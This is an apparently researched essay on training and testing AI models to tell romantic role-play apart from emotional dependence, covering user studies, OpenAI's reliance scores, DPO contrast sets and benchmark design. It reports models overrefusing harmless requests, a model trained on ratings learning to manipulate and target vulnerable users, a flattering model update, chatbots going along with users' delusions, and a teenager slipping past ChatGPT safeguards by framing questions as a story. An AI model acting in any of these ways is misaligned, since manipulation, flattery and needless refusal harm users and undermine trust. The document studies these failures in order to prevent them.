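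Some evidence supports them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with a companion, though the human pairs had first met face to face. It would also be odd for a model to treat something as a symptom when, according to the review Dolan reported, researchers haven't established it as a disorder.

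The opposing view is that a user may be harmed without the model, or even the user, noticing. The most careful evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted how much one language model sought a relationship with users, including by showing emotion, claiming experiences and expressing interest in a bond. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to have short conversations with different versions every weekday for four weeks.

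People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew. After a month, these participants wanted future AI companionship more than those who had talked to the colder versions, and their emotional and social health was no better. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. So when an adult defends wanting an AI companion as a free choice, the product has partly created that preference.

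Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a cost of AI use that is even harder to notice in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. They had also spent more time with others, partly because they asked people for help that they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot.

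However, 84% of those participants used AI mainly for productivity. If a small average effect on loneliness were reason enough to talk to a user about attachment, the model would also have to raise it with people who ask for help with spreadsheets. Participants had also agreed to the break and knew when it would end, so the results don't predict what would happen if a company took Klaus away. Kirk's findings support changing how models behave towards everyone more than they support questioning a particular user.

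When there is no sign of harm, the model should leave the relationship alone. The probability of dependence is then close to the base rate, so most people who got an unprompted talk about human connection wouldn't need it. The model can still avoid encouraging dependence by never pleading with any user to stay or claiming to suffer when they leave. Contented users lose almost nothing from this precaution, so it is justified even when the probability of dependence is close to zero.

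### Playing a lover without claiming to be one

Jang's post says OpenAI doesn't want to give the assistant traits that could invite dependence and confusion, such as a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death. A courier in a love story set in wartime Lisbon needs all three. The restriction makes sense for an assistant speaking as itself, but applying it to characters would make most love stories impossible.

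The difference can be clear in the wording. "I've loved you since the night you hid me from the police" is part of Inês and the courier's story, while "I've loved you since you first logged on" is a claim about the user and the software. A character can be as passionate as the author wants if his feelings come from events in the plot. The model should avoid bringing the user's real life into the romance or intensifying it faster than the user does. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of diaries and interviews from 16 young adults, found that companion products raised the emotional intensity and blurred real life with fantasy.

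The end of a session is a good test. The courier may be jealous of Inês's husband and beg her to board the boat, but he shouldn't beg the user to stay up when they type "bed now, work tomorrow". Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that a companion never express jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves, and that conversations end naturally. The model could write, "(Goodnight. He'll be on the quay when you want to go on.)"

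If the user sincerely asks whether the model loves them, the model should answer as itself. Kaffee and colleagues say a chatbot maintains a boundary when it resists a user's attempt to give it human qualities. Doing so would be out of place while the model is playing the courier in a romantic scene, but it suits a sincere question. The model might reply, "I'm an AI, and I can't honestly tell you that I love you. I can listen, though, and I'd like to hear what happened today."

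Kirk's trial suggests that this restraint needn't make a model less useful, since participants rated the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions about equally helpful. But too much restraint carries a risk. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the month, 15.8% felt worse, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The trial changed many features at once, so it can't show what would happen if a model stayed warm and only stopped declaring love.

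Tom is the hardest case because there is no plot for his feelings to belong to. Some users treat a companion like him as a story without an ending and understand "I love you" as a line in it. If the user has made that clear and shows no sign of harm, Tom can say it as a character. If he has said it every night for two years to someone who believes him, the model shouldn't keep saying it, but stopping without explanation would be another abrupt change of persona. It would be kinder to tell the user what is changing and why, and to keep Tom's name, humour and memory of the user's life.

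## Training a model to respond differently

A language model composes its replies using its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Writing down a rule for how the model should answer Inês and how it should answer Tom's user doesn't change those weights. The developer has to turn the rule into examples, adjust the weights to fit those examples and check the result.

### From a rule to examples

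To train a model to play a lover in a story without encouraging the user to depend on it, a developer first has to decide what counts as dependence, including in awkward cases such as a user who misses a day's work to finish a chapter. The developer then needs example conversations. Real love scenes from users who have agreed to share them are varied but intimate. Using invented scenes avoids exposing anyone, but they include only the kinds of dependence that their writer, often another language model, came up with.

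Experts then write good replies. The developer should probably hire both clinicians, who can judge whether a fictional courier's plea might keep a sleepless user online, and romance writers, who would be better at spotting an aside that ruins the scene.

Experts can't read millions of replies, so the developer also builds a grader, usually a language model that marks replies against written criteria. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used one to score 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the grader. Errors at that rate matter more in training than in a benchmark, because training reinforces whatever earns high marks. If a grader rewards every reply that mentions friends, the model will learn to mention friends even during a love scene.

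The developer can now fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer then measures again, using conversations that weren't in the training set.

### The same words in four contexts

The most useful examples for this problem are contrast sets, groups of conversations that are nearly the same but need different replies. The table shows one in which the user's latest message is always "I love you. Don't ever leave me."

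| What came before | Preferred reply | Replies to reject |
|---|---|---|
| The user set up the Lisbon scene and is playing Inês. Nothing suggests dependence. | The courier answers in character and may say that he loves her. | A reminder that the courier is an AI |
| The scene is the same, but the user has mentioned out of character that they missed work three days running to keep it going. | The courier answers briefly. A note in brackets then asks about work and suggests a place to stop for the night. | The courier begs her to stay until morning; the model abandons the story |
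| There is no story. The user is chatting to the assistant and has plans with friends on Saturday. | The model thanks the user warmly, is honest that it's an AI and can't return the feeling, and carries on the conversation. | "I love you too"; a lecture about isolation |
| There is no story. The user has stopped answering a sister's calls and can't sleep when the chatbot is unavailable. | The model is equally honest, stays in the conversation and asks about the sister. | "I love you too. I'm all you need"; a helpline number and nothing else |

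The two middle rows are easy to leave out. A developer who trained only on contented role-players and isolated companion users would teach the model to treat fiction as a sign that the user is fine and sincerity as a sign that something is wrong. The model would then keep writing the courier story for a compulsive storyteller and give a sincere but contented adult a talk about human connection.

Small details need to vary too, or the model may learn to rely on them. Some of the stories should have no asterisks or quotation marks, and some of the sincere users should mention a novel. In a 2020 experiment, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues paid people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse each verdict. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews relied partly on irrelevant clues, such as the film's genre, while those trained on both versions relied on them less.

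OpenAI's Model Spec contains similar material. OpenAI explains that many of the Spec's examples pair a compliant reply with a violating one, often for a hard prompt near a decision boundary. Those examples are few and mainly help people understand the rules, and OpenAI uses many more for training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, the company taught the model the Spec with a large, varied set of examples that apply its principles to real situations.

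### What training does with one pair

Developers can train on such pairs in several ways. One standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, the training process tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

In the last row of the table, x is the conversation so far, including the sister and the declaration of love. The preferred reply, y_w, asks about the sister, and the rejected reply, y_l, is "I love you too. I'm all you need." The term π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to conversation x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely training has made a reply. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number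 into one between 0 and 1. The constant β is often about 0.1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred reply a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, so the rejected reply is about 148 times as likely. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms in the formula are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training moves the log-probabilities to −38 and −39, the term in brackets becomes 2 − (−4) = 6. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.437, and the preferred reply is now about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

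This pair alone teaches the model nothing about stories, because the model could reduce the loss just as well by professing love less often in every conversation, including the Lisbon scene. The contrast set prevents this because, in the first row, the courier's "I love you too" is preferred over the talk about being an AI.

Suppose the developer uses the same two replies in both contexts and the model ignores the context, so that training shifts its preference between the replies equally in both. If z is β times the shift towards restraint, the total loss is −log σ(z) − log σ(−z). Its lowest possible value is 1.386, at z = 0, where training began. The loss can fall further only if the model uses the rest of the conversation to choose between the replies.

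DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so training can make both replies in a pair less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair. In 2024, Noam Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model to refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies were too similar. A good contrast set therefore combines slightly different contexts with very different replies.

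### OpenAI's retraining in October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI didn't name its training objective, but it described a five-step process. It defined the potential harms, began to measure them using test conversations, real usage data and user research, and had outside experts review its definitions and policies. It then trained the model further and changed the product. The fifth step was to measure again and repeat the process where necessary. OpenAI used "taxonomies", its name for detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, both to teach the model and to track its performance.

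More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, while others analysed or rated replies from different models, or gave general guidance. In OpenAI's published example for emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The new model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what the user gets from people, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. That is a good answer to a sincere user, but Inês would find it strange coming from a fictional courier.

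OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance:

| Measurement | Older model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | Compliant replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Expert review (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guidelines |

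The automated result looks much better than the experts' result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores as 0.507 and 0.976, so failures fell by 95%. The comparison with GPT-4o, a different starting point, may account for some of the difference. The grader may account for more, because it applied the taxonomies that OpenAI had also used for training. A clinician can dislike a reply that follows those taxonomies perfectly, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had also built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which makes the older model's score look worse than its everyday performance and probably exaggerates the improvement.

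Neither the announcement nor the addendum reports how the update affected fiction writers. OpenAI didn't publish how often the new model interrupted a love scene or mistook a character's words for the user's. In principle, a model could score 97% by answering every declaration of love, including those in fiction, with a paragraph about friends. The same update raised the model's score for avoiding prohibited sexual or exploitative content from 0.785 to 0.910. If a novelist found ChatGPT more prudish that October, the cause could have been the training on reliance, the stricter handling of sexual content or the new router.

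### Scores in 2026

After the update, OpenAI made emotional reliance one of the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. The October test had asked whether the last reply in a fixed conversation was acceptable. By July 2026 the company was also using a language model to play a difficult user, so that the conversation could develop in response to what the tested model wrote. The score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. These are the main results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update:

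| Model | Published | Compliant replies on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | July | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | July | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | July | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | August | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | August | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | August | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August version) | August | 96.5% |

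Progress hasn't been steady. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the two models broadly comparable, however, and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new one on real users. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between reports because it keeps changing its tests and policies.

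Scoring each reply separately can also make a long conversation seem safer than it is. If 96.1% of replies comply and failures are independent, about 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. At 98.9%, about 20% would. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also designed the simulated users to be harder than real ones.

OpenAI's descriptions of this test don't mention anyone who is simply writing a romance, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a model improved by understanding users better or by becoming colder to all of them. A method OpenAI used for the July report could help. The company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results. It forecast, for example, that prohibited sexual content would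 rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI could use the same procedure on romantic role-play to count how often a new model leaves a scene that the old one would have continued. People would still have to judge whether each interruption was justified.

### Weights, routers and instructions

A developer can handle part of the distinction between romantic fiction and emotional dependence outside the model's weights. A router could send worrying messages to a more careful model, or the product could supply the model with instructions and indicate whether the user has switched on a story mode.

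An advantage of training the weights is that the model can use everything in the conversation when it replies. It can answer as the courier and add a note in brackets without changing voice. The training also applies wherever the model is used, including in other companies' apps. But retraining is slow, and a mistake affects everybody who uses the model until the next version.

A router is quicker to change, and a developer can train the model behind it specifically for distress. OpenAI listed both rerouting and retraining among its October changes. But a router has to make a yes-or-no decision before the reply is written, so it needs a classifier, which will produce many false alarms because the cases it looks for are rare. Switching models in the middle of a scene can also make the courier sound like a different man, as writers complained when ChatGPT began doing it. That disruption is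 acceptable when a message may be about suicide, but it seems too great for an ambiguous declaration of love.

Instructions are the easiest of the three to change, because a developer can rewrite them in an afternoon. They can also give the model facts that aren't in the conversation, such as the user's age. OpenAI trains its models not to take part in romantic role-play with teenagers but allows it for adults, so the right response to the same scene depends on age information that the product has to supply. A story mode could work in the same way. Other facts could come from earlier chats. OpenAI already tests GPT-6 Astra with a "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations, though the tests it describes concern self-harm and violence, not romance.

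An instruction only helps if training has taught the model what to do with it. If the developer never trains the model on examples of users who have story mode on and haven't slept for two days, the model may treat the setting as permission to ignore the lost sleep. It makes sense for the product to supply the facts, training to determine the reply, and the router to handle emergencies.

One layer can also make up for weaknesses in another. When the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor at avoiding prohibited sexual content, OpenAI released it with an extra filter on graphic erotica instead of waiting for another round of training. This makes the published scores harder to interpret, because OpenAI runs these tests on the model without such safeguards, while a romance writer using ChatGPT uses the model and the filter together.

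### What can go wrong

The most likely failure is that the model learns to refuse all romance. Clinicians and safety teams will tend to collect worrying conversations, so most training pairs may favour restraint. If 90% favour restraint and 10% favour playing along, a model that ignored the context could reduce its average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.325 by becoming more restrained everywhere. Learning to tell romantic fiction from emotional dependence could reduce the loss further, but there would be less left to reduce.

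Results from other subjects show that this trade-off occurs but can be avoided. OpenAI reports that in a biology test by SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity research organisation, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI also suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's good scores against manipulation come from refusing too much in general. On a broader set of sensitive requests, however, Astra was safer than earlier models and also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. A developer who wants the same result for love stories has to measure both kinds of error on them.

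Training can also teach a model to treat a message as fiction just because the user calls it that. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. If every invented scene in the training set contains the word "story" and no sincere message does, the model can get every example right by checking for that word. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the 16-year-old in *Raine v. OpenAI* got past some of ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story.

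In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises than older ones did, but they still sometimes responded poorly to creative writing and role-play about suicide. Romance may be even harder to handle, because a declaration of love is usually harmless even when it is sincere. The training set should therefore include users who type something like "Let's say it's a story. I love you, and I haven't slept since Tuesday", with a preferred reply that asks about the sleep.

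Training on users' reactions carries a subtler danger. A courier who begs Inês not to log off may get more thumbs-up ratings and longer conversations than one who wishes her goodnight. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training on simulated users in 2024, and the models learned to manipulate the users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so the change would hardly show up in an average score.

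OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In its Model Spec, OpenAI now commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment is good but hard to apply to romance, since a novelist with a deadline and a user who can't bear to say goodnight may both stay for four hours. Ratings given the next morning or a month later might distinguish these users, which total time can't do.

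Finally, a model can lose track of what is fiction in a long chat. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. By October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but that estimate covered conversations about self-harm and suicide, not love stories. In a romance, the model may forget the premise and start treating Inês's grief as the user's, or it may keep playing the courier after the user has stopped playing Inês.

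Short training examples won't prevent either mistake, so some of the contrast sets need conversations hundreds of messages long. One good set would pair the drifting Lisbon scene with a version whose opening message makes every later line, including the one about the sleepless night, part of a story about a lonely office worker. The preferred reply to that line differs between the two versions, and the model can get both right only by using an opening message it received hours earlier.

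## Testing whether the distinction works

Whoever writes an invented training example decides whether the user is playing Inês or speaking sincerely, so the right answer is known from the start. The transcript of a real conversation can show that someone typed "Don't leave me tonight" at 11.40 pm, but not whether they meant it. To test a detector on real people, researchers therefore need ground truth, an independent record of the right answer to compare with the detector's output. They need one such record for the fictional frame and another for dependence.

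### Where the right answers could come from

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside annotators | How the text strikes a careful reader | Anything the user didn't type |
| Clinicians | Whether the text resembles problems they treat | The same missing facts, plus differences in clinical approach |
| The user's own account | Whether the user meant the words | Habits the user hasn't noticed or won't admit |
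| A dependence scale | How strongly the user agrees with standard statements | Whether the user needs a companion, a story or a tool |
| Later outcomes | Whether sleep, work or friendships changed | What caused the change |

The annotators who worked for Nguyen and colleagues agreed fairly well, but this doesn't prove that they were right. They could all have made the same mistake, such as reading a spy story as a confession.

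The user is the best authority on the fictional frame, since nobody else can know whether they were speaking as themselves or as a character, but people's accounts of themselves can be hard to interpret. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users that Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, yet slightly over half described the chatbots with terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the chats that 244 of the users donated, more than 80% of sessions focused on seeking emotional and social support.

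Perhaps many users wanted company and didn't want to say so. But a person who plays love scenes for entertainment can truthfully call the character a romantic partner, and the language models that helped analyse the chats may have attributed a heroine's plea for comfort to the user. Only questions about particular scenes could settle which explanation is right.

Those questions should let people choose both "story" and "relationship." One man interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) was planning a ten-month pregnancy with his AI partner, Rachael, as part of a long-term role-play. If a form made him choose one, either answer would be false.

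Questionnaires seem better suited to measuring dependence, but they don't all measure the same kind. The scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has eight items, covering problems such as trusting a chatbot's answers too much and having difficulty functioning without it. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT could score highly without being emotionally attached to it. The scale also has no clinical cut-off, so researchers who want to label people "dependent" or "not dependent" have to choose a threshold, and their choice will affect the detector's error rates.

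*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapted a scale for dependence on a human partner by replacing the partner with AI and revising the items that still sounded romantic. Revising those items was reasonable for a study of adolescents, but it might make the scale less sensitive to dependence in someone in love with Tom.

A scale for closeness is a poor substitute for a measure of harm. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), people with a stronger bond to AI also tended to report that AI helped them flourish (a correlation of 0.53). A researcher who used that scale to label people as harmed would probably mislabel many of them. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found six studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, which drew on ideas as different as a theory of love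 and a model of behavioural addiction. The same detector could therefore do well against one questionnaire and badly against another.

### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians could judge the test cases, but they don't always agree with one another. In 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They weren't rating whether users were dependent or writing fiction, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well clinicians can make that distinction. It does show how much a score can depend on who does the rating.

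Suppose that each reply has one right verdict, and that each clinician independently reaches it with probability a. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

For this to equal 71% to 77%, a must be between about 82% and 87%. A flawless model would therefore score only 82% to 87% against a single clinician's verdicts, and a model that scored 97% would be reproducing some of the clinician's mistakes. OpenAI's compliance score of 97% is a different measure because it came from an automated grader, not clinicians.

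A panel of clinicians can be more accurate than a single clinician. If each of three clinicians is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, points out that averaging two experts' ratings removes some of their individual quirks. A model can therefore agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other, without being a better judge than either.

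Raw agreement can also make raters look more consistent than they are, because two people will often agree by chance if one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If clinicians approve half of all replies, 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If they approve 80%, the same agreement gives only 0.19. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human experts gave the same verdict on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

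Clinicians' disagreements may not be random, so adding more clinicians may not solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They differed most over suicide and self-harm, and some gave consistently higher marks than others. Interviews revealed three coherent approaches: one prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context.

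Three psychiatrists with these priorities might want three different replies to "I don't know what I'll do if you go". One would stop the Lisbon scene and ask about suicide, while another might stay in the scene to keep the user talking. Averaging their marks could favour a reply that none of them would give. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement in the data, so a good benchmark would publish each clinician's rating as well as the majority's.

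Replacing clinicians with a language model makes the ratings more consistent, but not necessarily better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), AI judges gave nearly the same ratings when they repeated the task, with reliability of 0.92 to 0.98. But when one of them, GPT-4o, disagreed with clinicians, it was most often by choosing "High Potential for Harm" where they had chosen "Best Practice". A judge that was as consistently strict about romance could mark down every story in which a character says "I love you".

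### What outcome studies have measured

Following people over time avoids some of these arguments, because researchers can check whether their lives got worse. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in the randomised trial that supplied some of the conversations for EmoClassifiersV1. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 981 people who completed the trial, out of 2,539 recruited.

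The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

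People who discussed personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Emotional talk therefore seems to be a poor proxy for dependence, which is a problem for any detector that relies on tender language.

Participants who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, showed more problematic use, and had less contact with people. But they chose how long to chat, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because lonelier people may have chosen to chat longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the decrease.

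Few participants resembled the people a dependence detector is meant to find. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. After the first week, the mean dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. None of the nine groups was told to write or play a story, so the trial can't show whether fiction affects people differently from companionship.

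The *Nature Human Behaviour* survey is closer to the subject because it covers Character.AI. According to Stanford University, people with small offline social networks who used the chatbots intensely tended to have lower well-being, especially if companionship was their main motive. So did people who were more willing to share sensitive personal information. But users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well. The university also says that some users felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, but a survey can't establish this, since unhappy people may also be more likely to seek support.

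The same researchers and others then followed users for longer in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later. Intensive use also predicted whether people would still be using chatbots at all, but using them for companionship did not.

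At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. That is plausible, but they measured all three in the same survey, and the same pattern would appear if people lost friends first and then turned to chatbots. The effect was also small. A one-unit difference in engagement, on a standardised scale, went with a difference of only about 0.02 in well-being through time spent with others. And 63% of the original participants didn't return, possibly including the most dependent.

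Neither of the Character.AI studies separates fiction from companionship. The survey offered motives such as entertainment and curiosity, but a person can play a love story for entertainment and still depend on it. The follow-up measured intensity of use, companionship and self-disclosure, but not whether the user was speaking as a character. Someone who played Inês every evening could score as high on intensity as someone who spent every evening with Tom. About 12 of the 331 people still using chatbots (3.6%) described them as romantic or intimate partners, too few to compare lovers with role-players even if the researchers had asked who was role-playing.

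### A test with real writers and companion users

In *AI Companions*, a report on a workshop Stanford organised with Anthropic, Linthicum (2026) calls the net effect of AI companionship an open question and asks academics for long-term evidence and shared benchmarks. A benchmark for telling romantic fiction apart from emotional dependence would need to start by studying people, because text alone can't show which of the two is present.

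Researchers could recruit consenting adults who use a chatbot to write romance manuscripts, to role-play romantic scenes, or as a companion. They should recruit from general assistants as well as companion apps, since Linthicum describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". Role-players need their own group, because a test with only polished manuscripts would be too easy. Kieserman and colleagues found unequal relationships in many Character.AI bots, and these include fictional dependence, which a detector has to recognise as fictional.

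Participants' own answers should decide their labels, whether they joined as novelists or companion users, because either group can include people who are dependent and people who aren't. The morning after a session, each participant would go through selected passages and mark whether the words were a character's, their own or both. They would separately complete a dependence questionnaire and a short interview about sleep, work and friends, and repeat both three months later. Some would also mark the same passages again after a week. If they change their minds about a passage, there may be no settled answer for a detector to find, so the test should count that passage separately.

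The passages should also match in emotional intensity, because otherwise a detector could succeed just by measuring passion. Readers who don't know which group a passage came from would rate how passionate it is, and researchers would then pair, for example, a companion user begging Tom with Inês begging the courier to stay. The detector should still receive everything that came before each passage, since the opening message may contain the story's premise. Researchers should also keep a second, unmatched set, because matching removes some clues that a detector could legitimately use in ordinary conversations.

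No person's sessions should appear in both the training set and the test set. If Tom's user contributed 20 sessions to the training set and five to the test set, a detector could appear to recognise dependence when it was only recognising the name "Tom" or a habit of never using capital letters. Each Character.AI bot should also appear in only one set, because two strangers who chat to the same popular bot, such as a mafia boss, will both have its greeting in their transcripts.

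The test should report separate error rates for writers and dependent users. With 300 writers who aren't dependent and 30 dependent users, a detector that never flagged anybody would be 91% accurate but miss every dependent user. The results should include the share of writers' sessions that the system wrongly interrupted, the share of dependent users it missed, and the same figures for people who are both writing fiction and dependent. It would also help to run a crude detector that checks only for asterisks and quotation marks. If an expensive model does no better, it probably hasn't learned much about the difference between romantic fiction and emotional dependence.

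Relying on volunteers would still be a problem. People who are ashamed of needing a chatbot are unlikely to donate their chats, and anyone who knows that a researcher will read a love scene may write it differently.

### How many sessions the test would need

If a detector interrupts none of 300 writing sessions, its true rate of false interruptions may still be above zero. When that rate is p, the chance of seeing no interruptions in 300 independent sessions is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

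p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of sessions. One false interruption would raise the requirement to about 473 sessions for the same assurance, and three would raise it to about 773.

The sessions have to be independent, which in practice means 300 different people. Imagine that 30 people contribute ten sessions each. A detector that understands one of a writer's scenes will probably understand the next, so the later sessions add less information. If the correlation between one person's sessions is ρ and each person contributes m of them, the effective number is

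n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 55 sessions, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 5%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for someone who writes often, because the errors add up over a year. As calculated earlier, a detector for all users of a general assistant would also need a much lower rate for half of its alarms to be correct.

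The dependent group is harder to fill. At a base rate of 0.15%, researchers would have to screen about 67,000 randomly chosen people to expect 100 dependent users, so they would have to recruit them deliberately. If the detector found 90 of those 100, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The test could estimate sensitivity and specificity, but the share of its alarms that were correct would not apply outside the test until somebody recalculated it for the real base rate.

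### What scripted users can and can't show

Simulated users cost far less, and whoever writes them knows the right answer. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues took 40 public accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions and had a Claude model recombine their features into 30 invented people. Some have a delusional emotional dependence on an AI. Others believe the AI is sentient or godlike, or that they have received a spiritual revelation.

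Another language model played these people in 16-turn conversations. Each conversation began with casual talk and moved through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The researchers also ran a matched version of every conversation, with the same opening and levels of distress but no delusion. They tested six chatbots in a total of 4,200 conversations.

When the researchers asked the chatbots to assess distress in the last four turns, the chatbots recognised it almost as often with the delusion as without it. Some then failed to act on it. The small open model OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37.2% of those turns without the delusion, but only 8.3% with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this weakness. In delusional conversations, chatbots were less likely to intervene the longer they had gone along with the user's premises.

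That finding matters for romance because a model playing the courier accepts the user's premise in every reply. It might detect that the user is in trouble and still continue the boat storyline. A test should therefore check how the model then responds, as well as whether it can classify the user correctly.

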